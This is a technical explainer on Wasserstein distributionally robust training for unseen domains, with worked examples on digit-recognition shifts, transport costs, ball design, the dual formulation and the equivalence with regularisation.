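# Wasserstein distributionally robust training for unseen domains and its effect on the spread of performance

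## Unseen domains and the worst case within a Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein distributionally robust training is used to fit machine-learning models that will have to work on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The robust version picks the model that minimises the highest average error over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability mass. Researchers hope that a model trained this way will also work in a hospital, a city or a style of image that was not in the training data.

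### A digit reader away from home

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained a small convolutional network, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. They tested it, unchanged, on four other collections of the same ten digits. The ± figures show variation across repeated training runs.

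| Test collection | What the images show | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| USPS | Handwritten digits scanned from US mail | 78.9% ± 1.7 |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits laid over patches of colour photographs | 54.8% ± 2.1 |
| SYN | Digits that a program draws from typefaces | 40.6% ± 2.2 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 28.3% ± 3.2 |

Random guessing would score about 10%, so a little of what the network learned carries over to house numbers. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lists nearly the same baseline for ordinary training on this benchmark, from 76.9% on USPS down to 27.8% on SVHN. Adding source domains does not remove the problem either. The PACS benchmark contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and researchers usually train on three of these styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared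 Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary training scores 95.9% on photographs, 86.2% on art, 77.1% on sketches and 76.0% on cartoons.

In this literature, a domain is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a postal scanner, a street camera or a program that draws digits. MNIST is the source domain, which supplies the training data. The other four are strictly unseen, meaning that training uses nothing from them, not even unlabelled images. Domain adaptation, a related technique, does need a sample from the target domain. Volpi and colleagues motivate the strict version with the example of a robot that has to label what its camera shows. Each task, environment and camera set-up yields another distribution, and the robot's makers can identify those distributions only once the model is in use.

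The accuracy falls because ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the loss only on data from the source. A data point z = (x, y) is an image x with its label y, and the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. ERM chooses θ to minimise the average of ℓ(θ; z) over the training points, which weights each kind of input by its frequency in the source. MNIST has no coloured digits, so performance on them has no influence on the choice of θ. Many values of θ reach the same low loss on MNIST, and they can differ without limit on other inputs.

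In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the excess loss of ordinary training in a new domain. The limit rises in proportion to the domain's distance from the source, and they use a toy problem with one parameter to show that no limit that rises more slowly would be correct. The loss in the toy problem is |1 − θz|, with θ between 0 and 1, and every source point is at z = 1. Ordinary training gives θ = 1, where the loss is zero. In a new domain where every point is at z = 1.5, the same model has a loss of 0.5, although θ = 2/3 would have a loss of zero.

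Domains can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, only the inputs change, while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a 7 is still labelled 7 when it gains colour or a busy background. Under conditional shift, often written as a Y|X shift, that relation changes, so the same input calls for a different label. A 1 with a long upstroke, as many Europeans write it, looks like a 7 to many American readers, so the right label for the image may depend on where it comes from. A single rule can be right in every domain under pure covariate shift, but such a rule may not exist under conditional shift. If it doesn't, a model that cannot tell the domains apart will do badly in some of them, whatever the training method. Volpi and colleagues address only covariate shift.

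### Distance as the cost of moving mass

"Near the training data" needs an exact meaning, and the theory of optimal transport provides one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for turning one pile into the other. It states how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and it must empty the first pile and build the second exactly. In formal terms a coupling π of P and Q is a joint distribution of two points, Z and Z′, in which Z on its own follows P and Z′ on its own follows Q. Every move has a price per unit of mass, the transport cost. If the price is simply the distance covered, the cheapest plan gives the Wasserstein distance of order 1:

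$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\,\lVert Z-Z'\rVert .$$

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while Q has half at 0.2 and half at 1.4. Let a be the mass moved from 0 to 0.2, which determines the rest of the plan. The remaining 0.5 − a at 0 must move to 1.4. Of the mass at 1, 0.5 − a must move to 0.2 to fill the gap there, and the remaining a moves to 1.4. The total cost is 0.2a + 1.4(0.5 − a) + 0.8(0.5 − a) + 0.4a = 1.1 − 1.6a. This is lowest when a is as large as possible, at 0.5, so the optimal plan moves each half to its nearer partner and the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The crossed plan, with a = 0, would cost 1.1.

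The order-2 Wasserstein distance averages the squared distances and then takes the square root. It puts the same two distributions about 0.32 apart, because squaring gives the longer move more weight. A figure such as 0.3 is meaningful only for a given order and transport cost. For images or survey records, the choice of cost determines which domains count as neighbours.

### The min-max objective and its guarantee

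The Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of its centre. The centre is usually the training sample itself, written P̂, with equal mass on each training point. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big].$$

For each candidate model, the inner part finds the largest expected loss over all distributions in the ball. The outer part picks the model for which this largest loss is smallest. When r = 0, the ball contains only the empirical distribution of the sample, so the problem reduces to ordinary training. The inner part ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a dual form makes it computable, at least approximately.

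V(θ) denotes the inner value, the largest expected loss over the domains in the ball. By definition, the model's expected loss in every domain inside the ball is at most V(θ). This holds for any θ, however it was found; training serves only to lower V(θ). The guarantee covers the average loss over a domain, so the model can still do badly on single images. It also bounds loss, while the tables in most papers report accuracy. With the logarithmic loss, this bound only loosely limits the error rate, which is at most the expected loss divided by 0.69, so even a guaranteed loss of 0.35 allows errors on half the images.

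The ball is centred on a sample, so part of its radius covers sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that a large enough ball around the sample contains the true source distribution with any chosen level of confidence. The worst-case value is then an upper confidence bound on the loss on fresh data from the source. Covering an unseen domain takes a larger radius. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the source to the new domain plus the distance from the source to the sample is always enough, but nobody can measure the first distance without data from the new domain.

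The min-max objective limits the largest loss but does not make the losses equal, although Volpi and colleagues begin from the wish for a system that performs "uniformly well across multiple populations". In the toy problem with r = 0.5, the worst-case loss of a model θ is 1 − 0.5θ, which is smallest at θ = 1, with a value of 0.5. That model has a loss of 0 in the source and 0.5 in the domain at z = 1.5. The model θ = 0 has a loss of 1 in every domain, so its losses are equal but its worst-case loss is twice as high. The min-max criterion therefore selects θ = 1, despite its uneven losses. Ordinary training finds the same model, and Li and colleagues note that the two methods coincide here for every radius below 1.

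Outside the ball the objective sets no limit at all. One can obtain a limit by adding an assumption about the loss, namely that it changes by at most L per unit of distance that a data point moves (L is the Lipschitz constant). Li and colleagues prove that the excess loss in a new domain is then at most

$$L\times(\text{distance from the new domain to the ball})+\Lambda_r+\text{terms that do not depend on } r .$$

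Here the ball is centred on the true source distribution, and the first term includes only the part of the gap that the ball fails to cover. Λ_r is the amount by which the worst-case loss in the ball exceeds the source loss, for the model that is best on the source, and it never falls as r grows. In the toy problem Λ_r equals r, so until the ball reaches the new domain, increasing the radius adds as much to the second term as it takes from the first. Beyond that point, a larger radius only makes the bound worse. A larger radius can improve the bound only where the source-optimal model is less sensitive to small shifts than the constant L allows.

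### Why move data points instead of reweighting them

The most popular alternatives to the Wasserstein distance compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the centre averages the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. It is infinite if Q gives any mass to a point that has none at the centre. A KL ball round a training sample therefore contains only reweighted versions of that sample, in which some images count for more and others for less. Namkoong, Deng and Kumar (2025), in *Lecture 2* of a course on trustworthy AI, contrast this reweighting with a Wasserstein ball, which perturbs the data values themselves. Reweighting MNIST cannot produce a coloured house number, which is the reason Volpi and colleagues give for using Wasserstein distances. The restriction matters even when the domain stays the same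 because, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball round the sample contains it with probability zero.

Some relatives of the KL divergence, such as total variation distance, allow new points but ignore how far away those points are. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is itself a transport distance that assigns the same value of 1 to every move, so a slight change of shade counts as much as a change to a meaningless image.

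Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the consequence with three versions of a photograph, each summarised by a histogram of its 256 grey levels. The observed version comes from a poor device and has lost contrast, the true image has full contrast, and a third, pathological version is too dark to make out. Measured from the observed version, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The order-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so a ball of radius 40 includes the true image and excludes the dark one. Gao and Kleywegt built the example to make this point, so it is little evidence of how often the two measures rank images in opposite orders in practice. It also depends on the distance between two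 grey levels matching how different they look. Pixel-by-pixel distances between whole images are a much poorer guide to how different the images look.

### Origins in robust optimisation

The min-max formula predates its use in machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and optimised against the worst value in a set, an approach that received little attention until Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others revived it in the late 1990s. Early distributional versions fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance, which very different distributions can share. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal first studied sets of distributions with a limit on transport cost in 2007, for choosing investment portfolios,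 and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn later showed that many such problems reduce to finite convex programs. Most of this work addressed sampling error. Li and colleagues observe that the usual guarantees let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes the method better suited to overfitting than to a change of domain. Volpi and colleagues applied it to unseen domains, where collecting more source images does not close the gap between domains.

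### Four kinds of variability

Claims that a robust method is "more stable" or has "lower variance" can refer to four different quantities. Variability across domains is the difference between 78.9% on USPS and 28.3% on SVHN in the digit experiment, and it is what matters to a user in an unseen domain. Variability across training runs is the ± beside each of those figures, which is at most 3.2 points. *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (2025) also reports this kind, as the standard deviation over five random seeds. Variability across resampled training sets is the change in performance when a new sample is drawn from the same source. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) refers to this kind when it describes its Wasserstein solutions as more stable, with performance that varies less at a fixed sample size. Variability across individual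 examples is the scatter of losses within a single dataset. Namkoong and colleagues show that worst-case reweighting within a small chi-squared ball (a relative of the KL ball) amounts to penalising the standard deviation of the loss over the training examples, and they describe an experiment on 120 dog breeds in which such reweighting evened out the error rates between breeds. Because that experiment compared classes within one dataset and used reweighting, it is not evidence that a Wasserstein ball evens out performance across domains. Low variability of one kind also does not imply low variability of another, since a network can give the same answers with every seed and still misread house numbers.

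## Deciding which shifts the ball contains

Apart from the radius, four settings determine which domains lie inside a Wasserstein ball: its centre, the cost of moving an input, the cost of changing a label, and the order of the distance. The modeller has to choose all four without data from the unseen domain.

### The centre

Volpi and colleagues had one source domain, so the training sample was the obvious centre for the ball. With data from several hospitals, the simplest option is to pool the records and draw one ball around them. Every record then has equal weight, so hospitals with more patients have more influence on the centre. Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources*, point out that pooling also distorts the shape of the data. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve with variance 1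 in each of two equally large hospitals, with a mean of 0 in one and 4 in the other. The pooled distribution has two humps and a variance of 5, unlike the distribution in either hospital.

The Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared order-2 distances to the sources. In this example it is a single bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1, so it keeps the shape the sources share. Lau and Liu (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proposed it as the centre of the ball, and *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) applies the idea to learning graphs from several data sources. If a third hospital differs from the first two only in its mean, the barycentre is a better guess at its distribution than the pooled records. An order-2 ball around the barycentre includes both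 original hospitals at radius 2, while a ball around the pooled records needs a radius of more than 2.3.

Rychener and colleagues prove that the variance of a barycentre computed from samples is too small on average, and that with order 1 a barycentre of two sources is simply the source with the larger weight. Barycentres can also change abruptly when the sources change slightly. Suppose one source is split equally between the bottom-left and top-right corners of a square, and the other between the two remaining corners. The barycentre pairs each point of one source with the nearest point of the other and takes the midpoint of each pair. If the square is slightly too wide, the pairs are vertical and the midpoints lie halfway up the left and right sides. If it is slightly too narrow, the pairs are horizontal and the midpoints lie on the top and bottom edges. In an ordering problem built on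 this square, the robust order for one product jumps from zero to about half a unit as the width passes the height, whatever the radius.

With squared pixel distance, each image in the barycentre is a pixel-by-pixel average of matched source images, so a barycentre of photographs and sketches would consist of blends in neither style. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless uses barycentres for domain generalisation, with a separate one for each class.

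Another option is to give each source its own ball. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, draw an order-1 ball round every source and add all mixtures of distributions from these balls. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it can't exceed the largest worst-case loss over the individual balls. Training therefore minimises that largest loss. With every radius at zero, this is group DRO. The design covers distributions close to an outlying hospital's, whereas a single ball round the pooled data might reach them only with a radius large enough to include many other distributions. However, the method requires the source of each record, and one odd or badly recorded source can determine which model is chosen. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious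 Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, apply the same design to groups within a dataset, such as waterbirds photographed on land. They divide the radius by the square root of the group's size, because a small sample gives a less accurate estimate of its group's distribution.

Rychener and colleagues prefer the intersection, which keeps only the distributions that lie in every ball, so each additional source shrinks the set. This suits a new domain that resembles all the sources, but the modeller needs a prior belief about how far the new domain is from each source. They find that without such beliefs, the source data do not improve the performance guarantee. If the balls are too small, they may have no distribution in common. The size of the optimisation problem also grows exponentially with the number of sources.

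Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, compared several of these designs on a retailer's problem of how much of two products to order before demand is known. Each source and each of the 100 unseen test domains had its own bell-shaped demand distribution with a randomly drawn mean. The table gives the average cost in those test domains, with 200 to 500 samples per source. A negative cost is a profit.

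| Design | 2 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 39.93 | 8.25 |
| Order-1 ball round pooled data | 39.93 | 8.25 |
| Barycentre without a ball | 26.32 | 1.48 |
| Intersection of order-1 balls | 12.43 | Too costly to compute |
| All mixtures of the sources (group DRO) | 14.04 | −18.04 |
| Set learned from the sources with a kernel method | 7.53 | −20.66 |

The designs that keep the sources separate did much better than those that average them. Li, Xu and colleagues found the same on real sales of five coffee products, treating each in turn as the unseen domain. Group DRO had lower costs than pooling on all five, but only by 1.3 to 3.5 on costs of around 90. These results are weaker evidence about balls than they appear to be. The barycentre had no ball around it, and the pooled ball performed the same as ordinary training because of the order of the Wasserstein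 distance, not because of the ball's centre. Neither experiment included Konti and colleagues' design.

### The cost of moving an input

Distance in raw inputs has the merit of being fixed before training and the same for every model. In a table of measurements it may also have a plain meaning, such as years of age. For images, it suits work on adversarial attacks, which aims to resist changes too small to see. Volpi and colleagues wanted the ball to contain larger changes that leave the content alone, and their example is adding colour to a greyscale image. They therefore measure distance in the features of the network, meaning the numbers g(x) that its last hidden layer computes from an image x. Moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

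$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\,\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The last term makes the cost infinite if the label changes. The distance between two domains is the smallest average cost of any transport plan. This definition doesn't take a square root, so a radius of ρ corresponds to an order-2 Wasserstein distance of √(2ρ) between features.

A made-up example shows how much the choice between pixel and feature distance matters. Take images of 32 × 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. Every source image has a white digit on exactly 800 black pixels, and the new domain contains the same images with the black painted pure blue. Painting changes 800 values from 0 to 1, so half the squared pixel distance is 400. No other pairing of source and new images gives a smaller distance, because every source image has 800 pixels with a blue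 value of 0 and every pixel in the new domain has a blue value of 1. Suppose the network computes only two features, which move from (3.0, 1.0) to (3.2, 0.9) when the background turns blue. Half the squared feature distance is then 0.025, so a ball of radius 1 contains the blue domain if distance is measured on features but not if it is measured on pixels.

Raising the pixel radius to 400 would bring the blue domain into the ball, along with much worse shifts. Adding a bar of 20 white pixels to a 1 can make it look like a 7, and this uses only 30 of the 400. The larger ball would therefore contain a domain full of apparent 7s labeled 1, and the model would have to be trained for that domain too.

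A less obvious limitation of the feature cost is that the ball can exclude shifts that the network handles badly. The network's loss depends on an image only through its features, so it barely changes when the features barely move. The blue domain is inside the ball because the network already nearly ignores the background. If the network reacted strongly to colour, the blue digits would lie far from the originals, outside the ball. This is a realistic concern, because Volpi and colleagues note that standard models often perform poorly on populations unlike their training data, and a change of background can raise a network's loss only by moving its features. Whether features still work better than pixels in practice is an experimental question for the results on image domains.

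A learned distance also changes while the model trains. Volpi and colleagues call theirs an "adaptive notion of distance". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) reuse their transport cost in *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* and call it a learned distance measure. Suppose training multiplies every feature by 10 and divides the weights of the final layer by 10. Every prediction stays the same, but every transport cost rises a hundredfold. The blue domain's transport cost is now 2.5, so it is no longer in the ball of radius 1.

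So the set of domains within a given radius depends on the network, and the worst-case losses of two networks refer to different sets. The worst-case loss can even fall merely because the features have grown and the ball has shrunk. Volpi and colleagues update the weights using only the loss on images, so the updates do not push the features to grow for this reason, but nothing in the transport cost fixes the scale of the features.

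A representation from outside the model avoids the drift. In *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Si and Liu (2026) take a fixed linear summary of the inputs from earlier studies or other datasets and add a penalty for moves that change it. The ball then stays the same while a given model is fitted, and it contains mostly shifts that leave the summary unchanged. The method depends on the quality of the summary, so they add parameters that reduce the influence of unhelpful parts. They study linear regression and linear classifiers, where a useful summary is easier to write down than it is for photographs.

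### The cost of changing a label

With an infinite label cost, no radius allows any data point to be relabelled, so every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the centre, and only the inputs within each class can move. Jo and colleagues, who also combine a feature distance with an infinite label cost, note that the distance between two distributions is infinite if their class proportions differ. If 1s make up 11% of the source and 12% of a new domain, that domain is outside the ball at every radius. Their design avoids this problem because all members of a group share a label, and changes in the mixture of groups account for changes in class proportions.

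Fixing the labels restricts the ball to changes in the inputs, but it does not guarantee covariate shift. Suppose that half the data lie at x = 0 with label A and half at x = 1 with label B. If the two halves swap places, each point keeps its label and moves a distance of 1, but the correct label at each x reverses. An order-1 ball of radius 1 contains this reversed domain. The images that look like 7s but have the label 1 are another example of this problem. Only a small enough radius, or a transport cost that keeps the classes far apart, rules out such cases.

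If the label cost is finite, the ball includes distributions in which some points are relabelled. With a label cost of 2, for example, an order-1 ball of radius 0.1 contains distributions in which 5% of the points have new labels and unchanged inputs. These cover new class proportions, labelling errors and some conditional shift, such as when American readers take a 1 with a long upstroke for a 7. Konti and colleagues use a cost that applies to input and label together, so their worst case can alter both.

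The drawback of allowing labels to change is that relabelling often raises the loss more than changing the input by the same Wasserstein distance. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, switching the label raises its logarithmic loss from 0.01 to 4.6. Training against such switches makes the model less confident everywhere, which helps only if labels differ between domains. Wang, Si and Liu describe fixing the labels as the convention in Wasserstein DRO, and add that it usually gives simpler formulas.

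### The order of the distance

The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how the share of data moved trades off against how far it moves. Moving a share m of the data by a distance d uses m × d of the radius under order 1 and √m × d under order 2. With a radius of 0.1, both orders allow every point to move by 0.1. Order 1 also allows 1% of the points to move by 10, while order 2 lets them move by only 1. If the loss rises in proportion to distance, both order-1 shifts raise the average loss equally. Under order 2, moving 1% of the points raises it by only a tenth as much as moving them all, so the worst-case shift is spread over the data.

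Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that a ball of order 1 can fail to change the decision in planning problems with unbounded data. In these problems, the worst case can move a vanishing share of the mass ever further away. This raises the expected cost by the radius times the steepest slope of the cost, which is the same for every decision, so the robust solution equals the ordinary one at any finite radius. The pooled ball of Li, Xu and colleagues tied with ordinary training for the same reason.

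Under order 2, the solution does change with the radius. With a radius of 10, a newsvendor who has seen a single demand of 100, buys papers at 3 and sells them at 4 orders 100 papers under order 1 and 90 under order 2. In three problems about where to place facilities, Byeon found that the median cost was no higher under order 2 than under order 1 at any radius tested. In an image classifier, the order 1 solution may also change with the radius, because pixel values are bounded and the steepest slope of the loss depends on the network's weights.

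Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, report a case that favours order 1. Solutions under the two orders had similar average losses on fresh data, but the order-2 solution had much larger extreme losses. Across repeated training samples and a range of radii, the gap between the average of the worst 5% of losses and the overall average was consistently larger for order 2.

The setting is stochastic optimisation, not domain generalisation, with one decision variable, bell-shaped noise, and test data from the same distribution as the training data. Fonseca and Junca also designed the loss to have two equally good solutions so that the two orders would tend towards different ones. The tail therefore shows how individual outcomes vary within one domain, not how performance varies across domains or which order is safer in general.

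Their explanation of the difference also applies to other smooth losses when the radius is small. The worst-case loss then exceeds the average loss by roughly the radius times a summary of the slopes at the training points, where a slope is the rate at which the loss changes as a point moves. Order 1 uses the largest slope, and order 2 uses the root mean square. For example, one model might have slopes of 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four training points, while a second has a slope of 3 at all four. Under order 1 the summaries are 4 and 3, which favours the second model. Under order 2 they are 2 and 3, which favours the first model, even though it is very sensitive at one point.

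Kuhn and colleagues describe orders 1 and 2 as widely used. For unseen domains, there is a geometric argument for order 2. If a new camera shifts every image by the same amount, the new domain is equally far from the source under every order, so the same radius is enough to include it whichever order is used. At that radius, the order-1 ball contains the whole order-2 ball, plus distributions in which a few images have moved a very long way. Order 2 therefore covers the same uniform shift with fewer irrelevant worst cases. Infinite order, which Jo and colleagues choose for ease of computation, lets no point move by more than the radius. The argument for higher orders is weaker if the new domain changes only a few images, but drastically, because a higher order then needs a much larger radius to include it.

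## Turning the worst case into a trainable loss

No computer can check all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball one by one. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) mentions a general workaround that replaces the space of possible data points with a finite grid of scenarios. The grid is far too large for images, since a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and even two brightness levels per value would give 2^3072 scenarios. A better method is duality, which turns the maximum over distributions into a separate search around each training point, plus a minimisation over one number, the penalty parameter γ.

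### The dual in steps

An order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius r around n training points z₁, …, zₙ contains every distribution that some transport plan can produce from the training sample with an average squared distance of at most r². The search for the worst case can therefore consider a separate destination for each training point, as long as the average squared distance across all points stays within r².

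Now let γ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of squared distance. For any plan within the budget, r² minus the average squared distance is at least zero. Adding γ times this unused budget therefore cannot lower the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;Z')]\ \le\ \gamma r^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;Z')-\gamma\lVert Z'-Z\rVert^2\big].$$

Here Z is a training point and Z′ its destination. The last term can only grow if every point goes to the destination with the highest loss net of cost, whether or not the budget allows it. That highest net value is the robust loss of the point:

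$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2\big\}.$$

So at every price, γr² plus the average robust loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\Big\}.$$

A graph of the worst-case loss against the budget r² shows why. Mixing two plans half and half averages their transport costs and their losses, so the graph is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. For a given γ, the bound is the height at r² of the lowest line with slope γ that stays on or above the graph. Because the graph is concave, this line touches it at r² for some γ, and that is the best γ. The best γ is therefore the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the budget grows.

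*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states the result for any positive radius, a continuous loss and a continuous transport cost that is zero when a point does not move. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also allows infinite costs, which covers fixed labels. (Both papers measure the radius in units of transport cost, so with a squared distance their radius is r² in the notation used here.) Neither version requires a convex loss, so the dual also holds for neural networks, where the difficulty is computing the robust loss.

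For a ball of order k, the same formula holds with r^k and the k-th power of the distance. This k-th power must grow at least as fast as the loss, or the worst-case loss is infinite. For example, moving a share m of the data by r/m reaches the edge of an order-1 ball. With a squared-error loss, that adds roughly m × (r/m)² = r²/m, which grows without limit as m shrinks.

### Linear regression in full

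Suppose a model predicts the label y as θ·x, with loss (y − θ·x)². The label stays fixed, and the transport cost of moving the input from x to x′ is ‖x − x′‖². The model's error on training point i is eᵢ = yᵢ − θ·xᵢ.

Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most ‖θ‖d, and by exactly that much if the move is parallel to θ. The most harmful move of length d therefore increases the size of the error from |eᵢ| to |eᵢ| + ‖θ‖d, and the robust loss is

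$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_{d\ge 0}\big\{(|e_i|+\lVert\theta\rVert d)^2-\gamma d^2\big\}.$$

If γ is less than ‖θ‖², the loss outgrows the cost and the robust loss is infinite. If γ is greater, the expression peaks at d = ‖θ‖|eᵢ| / (γ − ‖θ‖²), where its value is eᵢ²γ / (γ − ‖θ‖²). Let M be the mean squared error on the training data. The dual then minimises

$$\gamma r^2+\frac{M\gamma}{\gamma-\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

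over γ. The derivative is zero at γ = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ‖√M / r, and substituting this value gives

$$\text{worst-case loss}=\big(\sqrt{M}+r\lVert\theta\rVert\big)^2 .$$

With M = 1, ‖θ‖ = 2 and r = 0.1, the bound is tightest at γ = 4 + 20 = 24. The term γr² is then 0.24 and the average robust loss is 24/20 = 1.2, which add up to 1.44, or (1 + 0.2)². Other values of γ give valid but looser bounds, such as 1.77 at γ = 10 and 2.04 at γ = 100.

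We can confirm the answer by building the worst-case distribution. At γ = 24, each input moves by a tenth of the size of its error, so a point with an error of 3 moves by 0.3 and a point with no error doesn't move. The average squared move is 0.01, which equals r². Every error grows by 20%, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.44.

Robust training picks the θ that minimizes √M + r‖θ‖. Suppose the model has one input with a mean square of 1, and the label is twice the input plus unrelated noise with variance 1. Ordinary training finds a weight of 2, which gives the M and ‖θ‖ used in the calculation above. The table compares ordinary training with robust training at several radii.

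| Radius r | Robust weight | Its mean squared error in the source | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss of the ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.84 |

Training with a small radius slightly worsens performance on the source domain and improves the worst case only a little. Beyond a radius of about 0.89, the model's best weight is zero, so its predictions no longer depend on the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues criticise this "overly pessimistic shrinkage toward zero". They take an earlier model with weights θ₀, trained on other data, and forbid any move that changes its predictions. Inputs can then move only perpendicular to θ₀, so only the part of θ perpendicular to θ₀ adds to the worst-case loss. Training therefore shrinks θ towards a multiple of θ₀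 instead of towards zero.

The norm in the transport cost also determines the form of the penalty. If the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one coordinate, ‖θ‖ becomes the sum of the weights' absolute values. The result is the square-root lasso, an established method that sets some weights to exactly zero.

### Equivalence with regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage complicated or sensitive models. The regression formula is an exact case of it, and order 1 provides others. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Under order 1, moving a point by d raises its loss by at most Ld and costs γd. At γ = L no move is worth its cost, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss and the dual gives

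$$\text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{average loss}+rL .$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that equality holds if the loss rises at an average rate approaching L as a point moves ever further in some direction. Any penalty per unit of distance below L then makes the robust loss infinite. With the label fixed, the absolute error |y − θ·x| and the logistic loss of a linear classifier both satisfy this condition with L = ‖θ‖, so the ball adds exactly r‖θ‖. Pixel values are bounded, so for images rL is generally only an upper bound.

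In *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wu, Li and Mao (2022) credit earlier work with the exact equivalences for order 1 with Lipschitz losses and for order 2 with squared error. They extend the list to other orders and losses for linear models, and prove that no loss outside their list has an exact equivalent.

L is hard to compute for a neural network, but the product of the layers' norms is an upper limit on the network's own Lipschitz constant. For example, three layers that each have a norm of 2 can stretch distances by at most a factor of 8. Liu, Jiao and colleagues study networks that cap this product, which also caps rL. But capped networks approximate complicated functions less well, and the true L may be far below the product.

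For a small ball of order 2, the dual also gives the penalty mentioned earlier, the radius r times the root mean square of the slopes. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the data has length g at a training point, moving the point a short distance d can raise the loss by about gd. The largest value of gd − γd² is g²/(4γ), at d = g/(2γ), so the robust loss exceeds the ordinary loss by about g²/(4γ). If G is the root mean square of g over the training points, minimising γr² + G²/(4γ) over γ gives a penalty of rG.

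In the regression example G is 4, so the approximation gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, close to the exact 1.44. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove that the approximation's error is at most r² times the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, which guarantees a close approximation only for small r. At r = 1 the approximation gives 5 but the exact worst case is 9, so a gradient penalty poorly approximates the worst case over a ball wide enough to contain a distinctly different domain.

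The constants depend on the transport cost. Volpi and colleagues use half the squared distance between features, so the largest value of gd − γd²/2 is g²/(2γ), with g now measured in feature space. Their paper gives g²/γ instead, because the final statement omits the factor of ½ derived in the appendix proof. For example, if the loss rises by 3 per unit of distance and γ = 9, the largest value of 3d − 4.5d² is 0.5, not 1. The omission doubles the apparent strength of the penalty but does not affect their training algorithm, which does not use the formula.

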